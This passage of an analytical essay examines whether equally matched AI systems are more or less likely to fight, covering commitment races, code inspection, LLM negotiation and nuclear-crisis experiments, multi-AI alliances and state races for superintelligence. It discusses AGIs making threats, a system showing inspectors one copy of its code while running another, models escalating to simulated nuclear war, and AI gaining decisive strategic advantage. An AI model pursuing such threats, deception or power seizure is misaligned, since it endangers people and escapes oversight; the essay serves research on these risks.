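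Even imperfect inspection could be enough. In the earlier example, where two equals each overrated their own strength by 20 percent, cutting the error to 12 percent would make a deal possible. Parties with a nine-to-one ratio of strength could already reach a deal without inspection, so in this case equals have more to gain from it.

Conditional commitments deal with the problem of trust. In the prisoner's dilemma, as in Salib and Goldstein's game, each party does better by cheating, whatever the other does. A program could commit to cooperate if and only if its opponent makes the same commitment, and the opponent would then gain nothing by cheating. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, object that such commitments refer to one another, potentially without end, and may require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may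 be impractical.

Zhu and colleagues propose a simpler alternative and prove that it makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent announces what it proposes to do, sees the other proposals and decides whether to commit. The proposals become binding only if everyone commits. However, the simulated environment enforces these commitments. Two AI systems about to fight would need a real enforcer, perhaps hardware that neither controls.

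Clifton gives several reasons why early AGIs might not inspect each other or redesign themselves to avoid conflict. They may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can do either. A very complex system's willingness to fight may also depend on so many things that only simulations requiring a lot of computing power could reveal it. And building a more transparent successor takes time, so a rival may gain an advantage in the meantime.

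Falling behind is a bigger worry for evenly matched systems. Suppose two systems each double in strength every six months, and one pauses for three months to make itself transparent. Its chance of winning drops from 50 to 41 percent if the two started level, but only from 91 to 88 percent if it started ten times as strong. A dominant system therefore loses less by becoming transparent, although it also has less need of its rival's trust.

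Clifton warns that agents who become somewhat better at making credible commitments may use this to make more threats, so partial progress could make matters worse. An opponent also has to verify that the code it reads is the code that will run, since a system could show one copy and run another.

### Commitment races

Being better able to make binding commitments does not solve the problem of incompatible demands, and may make it worse. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would have worse consequences, so its opponent gains by committing to a demand first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver wins by visibly throwing away the steering wheel, but if both do so at the same moment, they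 crash.

Suppose two equally capable agents would normally split a prize worth 1 into shares of 0.5, and would each get 0.25 from a fight, as in Tullock's contest. Either agent can bind itself to demand 0.7. If the other has made no commitment, this gains the agent 0.2. If the other has already bound itself to the same demand, they fight, and the agent gets 0.25 instead of the 0.3 it would have received by giving way. Committing is therefore worthwhile unless the other agent is more than 80 percent likely to have committed already.

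When one system is nine times as strong as the other, the threshold is still 80 percent if the demands take up the same part of the bargaining range. But a collision wastes only 0.18 of the prize, compared with 0.5 between equals. Equal strength therefore makes a failed race more wasteful without increasing the incentive to race.

Two AI systems that work at similar speeds are more likely to make conflicting commitments before either learns of the other's. Suppose each system commits at a random moment in the same ten-hour period, takes an hour to learn of the other's commitment, and gives way if it learns of it before making its own. Both will commit without knowing of the other's commitment 19 percent of the time. If one system's ten-hour period starts five hours later, the figure falls to 10 percent, and if it starts nine hours later, to 2 percent, because the slower system usually learns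 what its rival has done before it commits. Kokotajlo points out that clock time is only a metaphor here, since what matters is how much each agent has learned about the other when it commits.

Kokotajlo argues that advanced systems may bind themselves before they are wise enough to do it well, even if they foresee the danger. They would all benefit from thinking longer, but each gains by committing sooner. He thinks human threats are a poor guide because people cannot rewrite their own code to make a lifelong commitment. He is not certain that the problem will be serious. As a safeguard, Clifton suggests that agents commit in advance to a backup bargaining procedure that applies if their main commitments clash.

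### Different standards of fairness

Kokotajlo gives an example in which two AGIs each resolve to punish bullies. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead. When they meet years later, they are locked into war. But the two solutions recommend the same division when the parties' positions are perfectly symmetrical, so exact equals would not have this conflict.

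*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) compares games in which impartial standards favour different outcomes with games in which they agree. In one game, two agents get nothing unless they choose the same option. One option gives the first agent 4 and the second 1, while the other gives each agent 2. An agent that wants the largest total prefers the first option, and one that wants to help whoever has least prefers the second. Nash's bargaining rule favours tossing a fair coin between them, which gives the agents 3 and 1.5 on average. In a symmetrical version, where the options give 3 and 2 or 2 and 3, every impartial standard supports the coin.

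One study trained agents separately, using algorithms meant to encourage cooperation, and then paired them. In games with a single obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents usually cooperated. In lopsided games, they did somewhat worse even when they shared a standard of fairness, and much worse when they did not.

Agents that could switch standards did better, and failed to coordinate only when they had no standard in common. But an agent that accepts either of two standards ends up following whichever one a stubborn opponent insists on. This gives developers a reason to build stubborn agents, and two such agents may fail to agree.

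This is probably the best argument for parity among AI systems, and it fits the Munich experiment, where unequal players who set their own demands fought twice as often. But a dispute between equally strong systems can still be asymmetrical. If they want very different things, every available compromise may favour one of them by some reasonable standard.

### Experiments with language models

Language models already negotiate with one another, and experimenters can choose whether to pair models of equal or unequal capability. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over supply contracts. The buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low, and the seller did not. The two had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and both got nothing if they failed.

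Pairs of identical models agreed 98.9 percent of the time. When Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini, all 480 negotiations ended in agreement, and these mixed pairs captured about as much of the possible gain as identical pairs did. The difference in capability affected how the mixed pairs divided that gain.

| Seller | Buyer | Buyer's share of the gains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% |
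| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% |

GPT-5.2, the stronger model, did better than GPT-5-mini as both seller and buyer. Negotiations between two copies of GPT-5.2 took 2.68 rounds on average, compared with 2.46 when GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini and 2.03 when it bought from GPT-5-mini. This fits the idea that equally capable models negotiate for longer, but GPT-5.2 may hold out longer than GPT-5-mini whatever its opponent.

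The agreement rate was so close to 100 percent that the experiment could hardly have detected any harm from equal capability. It also counted contracts that lost one party money as agreements. The weakest group of models accepted such contracts in 19.2 percent of negotiations, while the strongest group never did when paired with copies of themselves.

General capability also poorly predicted bargaining success between models from different companies. All 1,440 negotiations between the three companies' top models ended in agreement, but Google's Gemini-3-Pro took 79 percent of the gains when it bought from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. When they swapped roles, Qwen3-Max took 61 percent.

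In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees in four parallel markets, without human intervention. Two markets used only Claude Opus 4.5, and one of these produced 186 deals. In the other two, each employee was equally likely to be represented by Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

People represented by Opus made about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. The side getting the worse deal may settle readily because it doesn't notice the disadvantage.

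Several other tests also measure how good an agent's terms are separately from whether it reaches a deal. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger models got better prices, and the seller's ability mattered more than the buyer's. The average discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points when different sellers faced a GPT-3.5 buyer, but by only 2.6 when different buyers faced a GPT-3.5 seller. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), models that reached deals quickly tended to gain less from them. Doubao 2.0 Pro took about two rounds and scored 0.55 on the benchmark's measure of surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 took more than four and scored at least 0.75.

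*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) comes closer to varying the balance of power. It gave the buyer, the seller or both a strong or weak alternative to a deal, along with low or high time pressure. The models mostly did not adjust to these differences. Weak sellers opened with extremely high prices, and models tended to concede more when strong than when weak. If AI agents bargain like this, the balance of power may have little effect on their demands, and a weak agent may provoke a fight by asking for far more than it could win.

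These agents were bargaining over money and could not attack each other. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) instead had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. They could choose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. After one side took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

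Each model also played one game against itself. Claude's game reached the nuclear stage on turn 4 and ended on turn 7, while GPT-5.2's lasted all 40 turns. Single games prove little, but these suggest that two equally capable agents can have a quick war or a long standoff, depending on their temperament. Payne's results also show that strength matters only if the other side expects its owner to use it. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had more nuclear power than its opponents, but it was reluctant to escalate and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won 75 percent.

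Payne did not vary the balance of power systematically, and Liang and Xu varied capability but gave the parties no way to fight. So none of these experiments tests parity in the sense of equal chances of winning. A direct test could have language models play the Munich game, with its different costs of effort, and compare how often they fight.

### More than two systems

With three or more parties, the balance depends on who sides with whom. Suppose A is twice as strong as B and twice as strong as C, and the odds in a fight equal the cube of the ratio of the two sides' strengths. A beats either one alone eight times in nine but has only an even chance against both together. An alliance can therefore restrain the strongest party, as the balance-of-power school expects. The alliance holds only if B trusts C not to accept a private offer from A and not to turn on B once they have won.

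Equal strength does not protect a system from such alliances. Suppose three equally strong systems each hold a third of a prize, and two of them consider attacking the third and splitting the whole prize equally. If the odds are proportional to strength, the two win two times in three, so each expects a third of the prize, which it already has. Under the cube rule they win eight times in nine and each expects 0.44 of the prize, so the attack is worthwhile unless it would destroy at least a quarter of the prize. Systems that can verify each other's promises, or merge their values in a joint successor, would form alliances more easily, for attack as well as defence.

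Parity among many parties may also be short-lived. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2025) models players who invest in power and repeatedly fight over resources, each for itself. The benefit of a little more power is proportional to H(1 − H), where H is the player's chance of winning. This benefit is greatest when H is one half, when the player is evenly matched with all its rivals combined.

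If H is a player's chance of winning, H(1 − H) is 0.25 for two equals, so both have a strong incentive to keep arming. For ten equals it is only 0.09. If one of the ten gets ahead, with a 20 percent chance of winning, its incentive rises to 0.16 while each of the others' falls to about 0.08, so the leader has more reason to invest than those trying to catch up. With only two players, a 60–40 lead gives both the same incentive, 0.24.

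Papazyan finds that once the number of players passes a threshold, the only stable outcomes are rule by one player or by a small group. The model concerns political power in human societies and assumes that power is easier to gain for those who already have more. If that is also true of AI systems, a large population of equals could turn into a few closely matched rivals, or a single dominant system, without outside intervention.

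### States that compete through AI

States may go to war over AI before AI systems come into conflict with each other. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's model to states racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Satellites can show a rival's tanks and data centres, but not which algorithms the data centres run. Delaney worries more that states will break their promises. He thinks a country that builds superintelligence alone would have a better than even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, after which nobody could hold it to its earlier agreements. Its rivals may therefore attack first. Delaney calls this pre-emptive war, though in Levy's terms it would be preventive.

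Delaney attributes essentially the same argument to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. That paper argues for mutual deterrence, in which each state does not bid for AI dominance because its rivals would sabotage the project. This requires states to be roughly equal in their ability to sabotage each other, which a state could achieve even if its own AI was well behind.

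Readers of Delaney's essay dispute the premise. One puts the chance of a decisive advantage below 10 percent, because even a superintelligence would struggle to reliably disable a rival's nuclear forces. Another expects the technology to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, and its military uses to spread too gradually to provoke an attack.

Whether one side gains by attacking another can depend heavily on how likely the other is to gain a decisive advantage. Suppose A is about to build superintelligence, and B will lose everything if A gains a decisive advantage but keep its present share otherwise. Suppose also that each side's share matches its chance of winning a war today. Then, whatever the present balance of power, B gains by attacking if the chance that A gains a decisive advantage is greater than the fraction of everything that war would destroy. If that chance is 50 percent,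 B would accept a war that destroyed less than half of everything. If it is 10 percent, B would accept only a war that destroyed less than a tenth.

Nuclear war could easily destroy more than half, so even Delaney's estimate may not justify it. Sabotage would be far less destructive and so more tempting, if it worked and did not lead to a wider war. The gap between the two AI programmes may matter more than the military balance. If B would build its own superintelligence within weeks, A has little time to exploit its lead, and B has less reason to attack.

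Delaney thinks more openness about AI capabilities would probably reduce the risk of war, though it could also alarm a state that discovers how far behind it is. He also suggests building AI systems that refuse to help their own country disempower others. Before relying on that refusal, a rival would have to inspect the system and get some assurance that the country could not later retrain or replace it.
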